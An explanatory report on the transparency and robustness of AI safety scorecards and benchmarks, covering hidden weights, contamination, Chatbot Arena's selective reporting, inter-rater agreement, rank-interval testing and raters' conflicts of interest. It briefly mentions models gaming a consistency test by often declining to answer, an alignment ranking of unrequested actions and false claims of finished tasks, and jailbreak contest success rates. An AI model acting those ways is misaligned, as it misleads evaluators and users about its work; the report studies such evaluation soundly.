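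Written judgements can be opaque too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would have to trust a secret score. Reviews of one company also don't show whether it is safer than its rivals, as a scorecard is meant to.

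### Have companies changed in response?

Publishers can fairly say that their scorecards measure practices and put pressure on companies, and were never claimed to predict disasters. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company adopts a practice, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A scorecard could therefore reduce harm even if its ranking were a poor guide to which company is safest.

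Scorecards may have led some companies to publish more about safety. Meta returned to the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 and published a more detailed safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller or updated frameworks. But legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching at the same time, and the companies might have published the same documents to meet them, even without scorecards.

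Other changes went against what the Institute wanted. xAI stopped answering the survey, and the four top-ranked companies retreated from their promises to pause. Numerical risk thresholds are still rare, although the Institute criticized this in earlier editions. None of the nine companies had run a trial measuring how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Public ratings may be better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to accept costly limits, but a handful of companies over two years is too little evidence to be sure.

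SaferAI's scorecard could allow a better test, because it includes a suggested improvement for each of its 780 marks. Researchers could check whether companies' next frameworks adopt those suggestions more often than similar changes that nobody had suggested. They would need to exclude changes that new laws require, and then find out whether the companies had carried out the changes they wrote into their frameworks.

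## Are there good reasons to keep parts of a score secret?

Publishers have good reasons to hide some test items and the names of graders, but a much weaker case for hiding weights. Each of the usual arguments for secrecy applies to only part of a score, so a publisher who accepts one can still disclose the rest.

### Developers can train on published tests

When test questions are online, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Researchers call this contamination, and models can then recall answers instead of working them out. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites studies of GSM-8K, a public set of school maths problems, in which models that scored well did much worse when researchers altered the questions.

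But publication also helps outsiders find bad questions. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that it stopped using the popular coding test because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 27.6 per cent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of that sample could reject working solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole test. If the problems had been secret, everyone else would have had to rely on their owner to find the faults.

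Contamination is a reason to hide questions and answers, but not weights. A developer who knows that a physics test counts for 10 per cent of the total still doesn't know what is on it. The table in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that version 5 of the Intelligence Index treats test content and weights separately.

| Test | Category | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | Yes |
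| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | No |

Although 60 per cent of the index rests on private tests, the public weights let readers investigate why the results changed. With version 5, the gap between the leading model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. A sceptic might suspect that the makers of open models had trained on public tests and that the private ones exposed them. But two of the public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, contribute

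0.10 × (68 − 37) + 0.15 × (59 − 34) = 6.9

points to the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the move to private tests can't be the whole explanation.

### Companies optimise whatever is weighted

If companies know the weights, they may work on the heaviest items and neglect the rest. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, explains that class size made up 8 per cent of the total score in U.S. News & World Report's ranking of American universities. U.S. News sorted classes into five size bands and gave each band a secret weight, "perhaps to discourage gaming the system".

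The secrecy did not keep bad data out. Even without the weights, anyone could tell that small classes scored better. Columbia University, which had climbed to second place, reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compiled enrolments from the university's online course directory and put the true figure between 62.7 and 66.9 per cent. He also found that Columbia had reported 173 part-time non-medical faculty to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government.

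Columbia University conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had overreported small classes, and gave a figure of 57 per cent for autumn 2021. It blamed outdated or incorrect methods. Stempel reported for Reuters that Columbia later agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students but denied wrongdoing. The errors may not have been deliberate, although every discrepancy that Thaddeus found in the student and faculty figures favoured Columbia.

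Secrecy also made the errors harder to spot, because U.S. News published the shares for only the smallest and largest classes. Even so, subtracting those shares from 100 left just 8.6 per cent for classes of 20 to 49 students, which Thaddeus thought implausible because most sections of Columbia's core courses should fall in that range.

Columbia submitted no data for the next ranking. U.S. News used government figures and its own survey, and filled the gaps with what it called "assigned competitive set values", according to The Daily Beast's *Columbia University tumbles down US News and World Report's rankings*. Columbia fell to 18th, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the drop came from better data and how much from the assigned values.

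Hiding weights changes incentives less than it seems to, because a company that wants the highest expected total will act on its best guess of the weights. Secrecy also works against the purpose of a safety scorecard, which is to get companies to improve. If raising an indicator makes a company safer, the rater should want companies to know how much it counts toward the score.

The better remedy is to choose measures that companies can't easily raise without doing what the rater wants. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2 of its Decision Index, which covers models that answer questions and state how confident they are. Each answer scores

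50 × [1 + c − (p − c)²]

where p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.7, it averages 74.5 points. If it claims certainty, it averages 70. The formula is public, and the best way to exploit it is to report confidence honestly.

Another part of the same index is easier to exploit. It rewards models for giving consistent answers when the wording of a question changes, and the top scorers did well largely because they very often declined to answer. Readers know that this test counts for 15 per cent of the index, so they can work out that exploiting it adds at most 15 points.

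### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and converts the votes into ratings. A 10-point lead means winning about 51 votes in 100. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4.

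Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users too rarely. That gives them an interest in the result, but others can check their main argument with simple statistics. If K versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the best of them will beat the average by about

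E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)] × σ

where σ is the standard error of one rating and the first factor is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For 27 versions that factor is about 2, so the advantage is about twice the standard error.

Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing (2026) supports Arena on this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimating that 27 versions yield a gain of 45 points when a model has only about 160 votes, but 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median at launch. Arena's 11 points and Messing's 10 both imply a standard error of about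 5 points at launch.

A company that can publish only its best score benefits from luck and from real differences between the versions it tests. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still gain those places. The versions a company tests usually differ, and the gap can then be larger. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

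Arena's operators think picking the better version is a benefit. The Decoder quotes them saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable when the public gets the version that won the votes, but the Llama 4 entry on Arena was a version customised to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

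The two sides also disagreed about access to data, which companies can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9 per cent of the data. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9 per cent, but it also counted models that anyone can download but whose makers keep the training data or code private. By the researchers' own figures, fully open-source models and these downloadable models together had 38.6 per cent, so most of the dispute is about which models to call open.

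Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to its own leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that companies can train for a particular test.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena has released its ranking code, logs changes to its method and keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. Any company may still test several versions of a model anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a version. Arena has not adopted the proposals to publish every private score and to set a public limit on how many versions a company can test at a time, such as three.

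Arena now labels the score of a model tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. How well this corrects for a lucky score depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. If it pools old and new votes, a lucky 10-point gain from 3,464 votes would still be about 6 points after another 2,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the gain.

Readers could not estimate the advantage themselves because they lacked the number of attempts, not because of Arena's scoring weights. The same problem could now affect safety scores, because Arena has added a ranking for alignment. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* ("AI evaluation platform Arena's valuation nearly doubles in ten months to $3.1 billion", 2026) reports that the ranking covers unrequested actions, misattributed facts and false claims to have finished a task. A company that tested 27 versions privately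 could publish the one that looked most honest.

### Some test items are dangerous to publish

A prompt that gets a model to help with a chemical weapon is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. That is a strong reason to withhold the prompt and the model's answer, but it doesn't apply to harmless items such as questions about a company's whistleblowing policy.

Publishing results carries less risk, although an attacker can use them to choose which model to try. In a November 2026 contest run by Gray Swan, 11.4 per cent of attempts broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 0.3 per cent broke GPT-6.1 Terra. Buyers and regulators need that information too, and an attacker could learn much of it by trying both models. A publisher who finds a serious weakness can warn the developer and delay publishing the result instead of keeping it secret permanently.

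### Graders may speak more freely in confidence

Experts may grade a company more honestly if it can't trace a bad mark back to them. This is plausible in a small field where graders may depend on AI companies for jobs, funding or access. But this is only a reason to hide who gave each mark, not to hide the marks themselves.

Each grader's marks matter because graders can disagree a lot. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular answers, accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average rating. The wording of the judges' instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. A publisher who used one judge and reported only the average would hide the largest source of uncertainty. MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, paid for this work, although the result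 reflects poorly on safety benchmarks. Confidentiality can protect the careers of human graders, but AI judges don't need that protection, so it is no reason to withhold their marks.

Graders who mark in confidence may be frank but badly informed. A fifth of the U.S. News ranking came from a survey in which university leaders rated other universities. Thaddeus repeats the writer Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion that these leaders may have relied largely on the previous year's ranking. Publishing several years of marks without the graders' names would let outsiders test this.

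### The rater may be selling its method

A company that spends money on a test may not want rivals to copy it. If it had to publish everything, it might not build the test at all, and the public would lose a source of evidence. This is a fair argument for keeping expensive questions secret, but a list of weights takes little work to write, and a rival can't do much with it without the tests.

Arena's revenue also suggests that a rater can publish its formula and still make money. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, even though anyone can download the code behind the ranking. Customers pay for detailed analysis based on users' feedback.

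Secrecy is a bigger problem when a rater's customers are also the companies it rates. Bansal and Maini worry about raters that sell training data to the developers whose models they test. They simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing the raters. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. As a judge, GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers in 51 per cent of comparisons, while Claude chose that copy in 39 per cent.

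The result depended on the judge, but without a neutral judge the experiment can't show which of the two was biased, or by how much. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see this effect in Scale AI's real rankings. Raters could declare their financial ties, as the two propose, without revealing any test questions, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to reject the proposal.

### Ways to disclose part of a score

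A publisher with a good reason to hide something can choose from several partial measures, each with its own cost.

- A public sample with a hidden remainder. Artificial Analysis has released some questions from AA-Omniscience and chosen them so that models perform similarly on the public and private sets. If a model later does much better on the public questions, it may have trained on them. Small samples make this check weak, since even 300 questions leave a standard error of about 3 points for a model that gets half of them right. A short test also has few questions to spare, and the physics subset in the Intelligence Index has only 40.
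- Retired items, released later. Readers can check old results, but only after people have acted on them, and the publisher has to keep writing new questions. The retired items may also be unusually easy. Artificial Analysis left 30 of the 70 physics questions out of the index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Dangerous items may have to stay private even after retirement.
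- Anonymous grader marks. These cost almost nothing to publish. In a small panel, however, a company may be able to guess who gave a mark, especially if the publisher also prints the graders' comments.
- Access for a vetted replicator. An outside team sees the private material under a confidentiality agreement and reports whether it gets the same score. Somebody has to pay for the work, every extra copy of the questions could leak, and readers have to trust the team.
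- Weights fixed and time-stamped before scoring. A publisher who doesn't want companies to see the weights in advance can still prove that it didn't choose them to suit the results. Before scoring, it posts a hash of the list, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. Afterwards it publishes the list, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Time-stamping takes little effort but is easy to get wrong. If six weights are multiples of five per cent, there are only 53,130 possible lists, and a laptop could try them all almost instantly. The publisher therefore has to add a long random string to the list before computing the hash, and reveal the string later. It must also post only one hash, because a publisher who posted 27 and later revealed the list behind one of them could still pick the weights that gave the ranking it wanted.

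## How can an outsider test a score, and what data does each test need?

An outsider can test a composite score by recalculating it, regrading the evidence behind it and checking whether the ranking changes under other reasonable choices. The usual methods come from the OECD's handbook and a 2005 article by Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, who also co-wrote the handbook. Nearly all of these methods need the scores that make up the total, but several work without the publisher's weights.

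### Recalculate the total

The easiest test is to recalculate the total from the published sub-scores and weights. A mismatch too large for rounding means the publisher made a mistake or left a step out of the description.

Readers could easily miss a penalty that is applied after the weights. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. Government policy counts for 60 per cent of a country's score, civil society for 10 per cent and general conditions such as the rule of law for 30 per cent. The score is then multiplied by 0.96 if the government uses one AI system that the index treats as an unacceptable risk, 0.93 if it uses two, and 0.90 if it uses four or more. A country with 60 points and two such systems therefore ends up with 55.8, but a reader who knew only the weights would calculate 60.

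The written method also appears to contain a mistake. Four of the civil society scores run from 0 to 0.8125, so rescaling them to 0–100 requires multiplying by about 123, but the formula multiplies by 81. Adeleke and colleagues have released their data and scoring script, so anyone can check which factor they used.

### Grade the evidence again

A recalculation uses the marks as given. To test the marks themselves, an organiser has to have a second panel mark the same evidence without seeing the original marks or each other's. Stelling and colleagues print their marks next to the supporting quotations, so the organiser would have to remove the marks first. The panel should also read the full safety frameworks, because the choice of quotations already reflects the original graders' judgement. Regrading all 780 marks would take a lot of work, but a random sample of 100 would estimate an agreement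 rate of 85 per cent to within about 7 percentage points.

Both panels need the same evidence from the same date. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies' replies to their first scores raised those scores by 9.71 points out of 100 on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A second panel without those replies would have seemed much stricter than the first.

The teams behind the transparency index have reported how often graders agreed in all three editions. Two people independently answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company. They agreed on 85.2 per cent of 1,000 answers in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM, and on 85.3 per cent of 1,400 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Wan and colleagues reported 89.4 per cent agreement on 1,300 answers for 2025, which leaves 138 disagreements, or almost 11 per company. Each question is worth one point, so companies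 with similar scores could easily change places if one grader had answered every question.

Percentages like these look better than they are, because two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Stanford CRFM reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 55 per cent of the answers by chance. For 2025, kappa would be roughly 0.75 if both graders gave points at a rate of about 31 per cent, the average before the companies replied. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers probably agree less, because letter grades for a whole domain leave much more room for judgement than yes-or-no questions do.

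Cohen's kappa is for two graders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, and *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), a guide by its inventor, explains that it also copes with missing marks and different kinds of scale. That would suit the Institute's panel, since not every reviewer grades every domain. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

For grades on a numerical scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same company. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the table, regardless of company. Alpha is 1 if graders always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

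Suppose three graders mark four imaginary companies, with 4 points for an A, 3 for a B and so on.

| Company | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average | Without grader 1 | Without grader 2 | Without grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fir | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Elm | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Hazel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

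Here Dₒ is 1.00 and Dₑ is 2.71, so alpha is 0.63. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8 and are reluctant to rely on anything below about 0.67. Most of the agreement comes from Larch and Hazel, whose grades are far apart. For Fir and Elm alone, alpha is −0.18, so the graders agree slightly less than they would by chance. A decent alpha for a whole scorecard therefore doesn't mean that graders can tell the middle companies apart.

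Four companies are also too few to estimate alpha precisely. Leaving out one company at a time gives values from 0.29 to 0.79. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, built a margin of error from this kind of leave-one-out calculation and found it much better than the usual method, which resamples the data at random. The free software package *krippendorffsalpha* does the calculation, so a publisher with nine companies could report a realistic margin of error, though it would probably be wide.

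### Remove one grader or one indicator

The last three columns of the table show the results of removing one grader at a time. Fir is ahead of Elm on the full average and stays ahead without grader 1 or grader 2. Without grader 3, Elm leads by half a point, so Fir's second place depends on grader 3's scores.

Alpha also rises to 0.77 without grader 3. It is still better to keep that grader's marks, report that second place depends on them, and ask grader 3 to explain them, because the grader who disagrees may be the only one who read the evidence closely.

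Removing an indicator works the same way, except that the tester has to scale up the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. The OECD's main example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. Removing two of them, telephones and electricity, left 18 of 23 countries at the same rank and moved none by more than two places.

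### Change many choices at once

One-at-a-time tests miss choices that matter only in combination. The OECD handbook therefore recommends a Monte Carlo analysis, which means repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn choices:

1. List the choices that reasonable people could make differently, such as how to treat missing answers, how to scale the indicators, which indicator to leave out (if any), whose weights to use and how to average.
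2. Pick an option at random for every choice, then calculate the totals and the ranking.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and record each company's place every time.
4. Report the rank interval, usually the range that covers the middle 90 per cent of a company's places.

Drawing random weights alone, as some researchers have done for AI leaderboards, covers only one item on this list.

The OECD's statisticians ran the full procedure on the Technology Achievement Index, using weights from 20 experts and three ways of combining indicators. Countries moved by almost three places on average from the original ranking. Changing only the combining method moved South Korea from 5th with the arithmetic mean to 16th with the geometric mean, using equal weights in both cases.

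A rank interval depends on which options the tester allowed, so a company that comes second or third in 90 per cent of the runs does not necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of truly being second or third. A tester can narrow the interval by leaving out options that would widen it.

SaferAI's published domain scores are enough for a small version of this test. Combining them with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, and either keeping all four domains or leaving one out, gives ten rankings. Anthropic comes first in six and OpenAI in four, and neither ever falls below second. G42 ranges from 3rd to 5th and Microsoft from 4th to 9th, while NVIDIA is always 8th or 9th. Anthropic's first place on this scorecard is therefore less secure than the agreement among rival raters suggests.

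Small errors in the data could change the closest of these results. SaferAI rounds its domain scores, and rounding alone could change the leader in two of the ten rankings. OpenAI's score for risk analysis is 28 in the summary table but 25 in the detailed appendix. If 25 is correct, Anthropic comes first in seven of the ten rankings.

### Find the choice that matters most

A wide rank interval raises the question of which choice caused it. The standard measure is the share of the variance that one choice explains:

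S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the result, such as a company's rank, and X is one of the choices. E[Y | X] is the average of Y for each option of X. If those averages differ a lot, the choice matters. Anthropic's rank in the ten versions of SaferAI's scorecard is a small example.

| Rule | All four domains | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis | Without risk treatment | Without governance | Average |
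|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 |

The variance of the ten ranks is 0.24. The averages for the two rules, 1.2 and 1.6, have a variance of 0.04, so the choice of rule explains 0.04 ÷ 0.24 = 17 per cent. The averages for the five sets of domains have a variance of 0.14, so the choice of domains explains 58 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent comes from how the two choices combine, because the rule changes the leader only when the tester keeps all four domains or drops risk treatment. Anyone trying to settle the order of Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore first debate which domains belong in the scorecard, especially governance.

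The OECD's statisticians calculated these shares twice for the Technology Achievement Index, first with the aggregation rule left open, then assuming that everyone had agreed on the arithmetic mean. Y was the average number of places countries moved. For each choice, the columns headed "total" include every combination involving that choice, so the totals overlap and add up to more than 1.

| Choice | Rule open: alone | Rule open: total | Rule fixed: alone | Rule fixed: total |
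|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 | — | — |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Which expert sets the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Method for turning opinions into weights | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Scaling | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | — | — | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When the rule for combining scores can vary, changing the weights alone seems to matter very little, but weights account for much of the variance in combination with other choices. When the rule is fixed, the two choices about weights matter most. This applies to any publisher that has announced an arithmetic mean, as the Future of Life Institute has, so its readers have more reason to ask about weights than you would think from the columns on the left.

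The method for filling in missing data made little difference in this example, but that may not hold for AI companies, because the four that skipped the Institute's survey are all in the lower half of its ranking.

### What the Global Index on Responsible AI found

Adeleke and colleagues published a test of this kind on their own index. They call it an independent pre-audit, although one of the index's seven authors also co-wrote the guide to the software behind it. The test compared 47 versions of the country ranking. Forty-two of them combined one of seven ways of scaling the indicators, one of three sets of weights, and either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The other five used only the order of countries on each measure, not the size of the gaps between them.

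Changing the scaling made little difference as long as the test kept the arithmetic mean, but changing the weights mattered more. Equal weights, which raise civil society from 10 to 33 per cent of the total, had more effect than random weights because the random ones stayed fairly close to the published weights. Removing single indicators did very little, and even the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by only 34 places in total, an average of about a quarter of a place each.

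Geometric averaging was among the most disruptive choices, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores. One zero makes an ordinary geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. The test therefore added 50 to each of the three main scores before multiplying and subtracted 50 afterwards. Even this softer version can reverse an order. Take one country with 60 for policy, 0 for civil society and 60 for general conditions, and another with 52 for all three. On the index's own weights, the uneven country leads by 54 to 52 on the arithmetic mean. On the adjusted geometric mean it gets

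110^0.6 × 50^0.1 × 110^0.3 − 50 = 51.7

and the even one still has 52. With equal weights, the uneven country drops to 34.6.

AI companies have similarly uneven scores. xAI's four domain scores from SaferAI range from 5 to 22, and several companies have an F in one of the Future of Life Institute's domains and a passing grade in another. The choice between the two means is therefore worth testing on any AI safety scorecard.

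Adeleke and colleagues based their published rank intervals on 15 rankings that use linear scaling and the arithmetic mean, and dropped each country's highest and lowest place. They left out all the geometric versions, on the grounds that the 15 they kept fit the assumptions of the index. That is defensible for readers who accept that a strong score can make up for a weak one, but readers who doubt this will find the intervals too narrow. Even so, about a third of the countries have intervals that span more than ten places. Norway is first throughout, the United States is 27th with an interval of 21 to 33, and China is 42nd with an interval of 40 to 72. Since the data and scripts are public, an outsider could add the geometric versions and publish wider intervals.

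### A test can be too gentle

A robustness test is reassuring only if the score could have failed it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* reports that shifting its two largest weights by five percentage points left the ranking of 31 jurisdictions almost unchanged, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but a shift that small can barely change the totals. Moving five points of weight from one category to another changes a total by 5 per cent of the gap between the two category scores. The Netherlands has the widest gap of any jurisdiction, 62 points, so its total could change by at most 3.1 points.

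Using equal weights was hardly a tougher test, because no weight changed by more than 3.3 points. Using the geometric mean moved Italy from 24th to 29th, and no jurisdiction moved further. The ranking may well be robust to weights, since a single common factor explains 70.7 per cent of the variance in the six categories, but the five-point test would have given a good result even if the ranking were not robust.

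Repeating the scoring had a much larger effect than changing the weights. Language models produce the index's first scores, which people then review. The Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3 in different runs. If the other jurisdictions kept their published scores, it would rank first on its best run and 19th on its worst. The weight tests alone would make the ranking look very stable.

A sensible weight test varies each weight across the range over which informed people disagree. AI Lab Watch gave 41 per cent of its total to topics that roughly match existential safety, and the Future of Life Institute gives that domain 17 per cent. A test that shifts weights by five percentage points would fall far short of that 24-point difference.

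### What each test needs

An outsider who has only the weights can't run any of the tests in the table. Most of the tests need scores or marks, and those that measure how much the weights matter don't need the publisher's weights.

| Test | Data it needs | Needs the published weights? | Possible for AI safety scorecards today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the total | Sub-scores, aggregation rule and any penalties | Yes | SaferAI; roughly for the Future of Life Institute |
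| Grade the evidence again | The evidence, the grading guide and the original marks | No | SaferAI; by domain letter for the Future of Life Institute |
| Remove one indicator | A score for every indicator, and the aggregation rule | Yes | SaferAI |
| Remove one grader | Each grader's marks, which can be anonymous | Only to combine domains | Neither |
| Find rank intervals | Indicator scores before scaling, and a list of missing answers | No | SaferAI; between domains only for the Future of Life Institute |
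| Find which choice matters most | The same data as for rank intervals | No | The same as for rank intervals |
| Compare scores with later outcomes | Total scores and a record of outcomes | No | Too few outcomes so far |

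## Who checks the raters?

Nobody is formally responsible for checking the organisations that score AI safety, and no law appears to regulate them as raters. Readers depend on what each organisation chooses to disclose about its funding and its ties to the companies it rates. EU rules for firms that sell ESG ratings of companies and US rules for credit rating agencies could serve as models. AI companies' outside auditors are also starting to face requirements, but an audit serves a different purpose from a public score.

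### Raters' money and ties

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns for limits on what they may build. According to its *Finances*, the Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. A copy of its *Financial Statements* is in the German parliament's lobby register. The Institute accepts no donations from big technology companies, governments or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, so it does not depend on money from the companies it grades.

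The rater still has an interest in the results, because it campaigns for regulation and low grades support its case. But that interest would push every company's grade down, so it is a better reason to question how low the grades are than which company ranks first.

Some of the Institute's donors have had ties to particular companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI now has an F, paid for the Institute's first grant programme. The Institute says its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and that he has no role in its decisions. Buterin has said his gift doesn't mean he agrees with the Institute's political stance on AI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

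Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's five directors, has donated too. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Institute's finance page says he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, but it does not mention the investment. There is no evidence that the investment affected the grades, which outside reviewers assign, and rival raters also put Anthropic first. Even so, the Institute should disclose it to readers, because Anthropic leads the ranking.

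The Future of Life Institute says it chose its seven reviewers partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest". In its 2026 survey, it asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them, or a material commercial dependency. The Institute could ask its reviewers the same questions about the graded companies and publish the answers. It could also say whether any of its grants went to a reviewer's organisation.

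Artificial Analysis, which calls itself an independent AI benchmarking company, has a commercial interest because it sells strategic advice, data services and custom benchmarking. Its home page names Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that publicly refer to its work, though that doesn't make them customers. Judging its independence would require knowing how much of its revenue comes from companies whose models it ranks.

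Artificial Analysis is more open about who helped with its safety index. It names NVIDIA, Microsoft, and model developers such as AI21, NAVER and Reflection as supporters of the work on its list of risks. It also names Gray Swan and Scale AI, which publish their own safety leaderboards. So if all three firms' leaderboards concentrate on the same harms, that is weaker evidence that those harms matter most than if the firms had never worked together.

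Raters can fail to disclose their own funding properly. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities. In *What is Epoch*, the group admits that it told only the contributors who explicitly asked about the funding, and calls this a mistake. It now plans to tell all contributors and to name the funders whenever it releases a benchmark. People who wrote questions for FrontierMath might have wanted to know who was paying, though the funding does not show that the questions favoured OpenAI.

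Evidence from credit ratings suggests that selling other services to a company can inflate its rating. In *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Baghai and Becker studied Indian rating agencies that also sold services such as consulting. An agency tended to rate companies that bought these services from it higher than other agencies rated the same companies, and the gap grew with the amount paid. Among companies with the same rating, those that had paid for other services defaulted more often, so the agencies' better knowledge of these customers probably doesn't fully explain the higher ratings.

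An AI rater may face less pressure, since a poor safety grade does not directly raise a company's borrowing costs. But the study is a reason to care even about ties that a rater discloses, such as SaferAI's help with G42's safety framework.

### Pressure on a published method

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is a warning against relying on a published method alone. It ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Each economy's total was a simple average of its scores on ten topics, such as starting a company and paying taxes. Governments cared about their rank, and some designed reforms to improve it.

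In August 2020 the Bank paused the report because of irregularities in the data. That December, after an internal review, it reported that staff had changed data for four countries in ways that did not follow the published method. It then recalculated their ranks.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
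| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and concluded in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data after pressure from the office of the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Staff first considered changing the method, for instance by including Hong Kong's data in China's, but then altered inputs on three topics instead, which raised China's score by almost a point.

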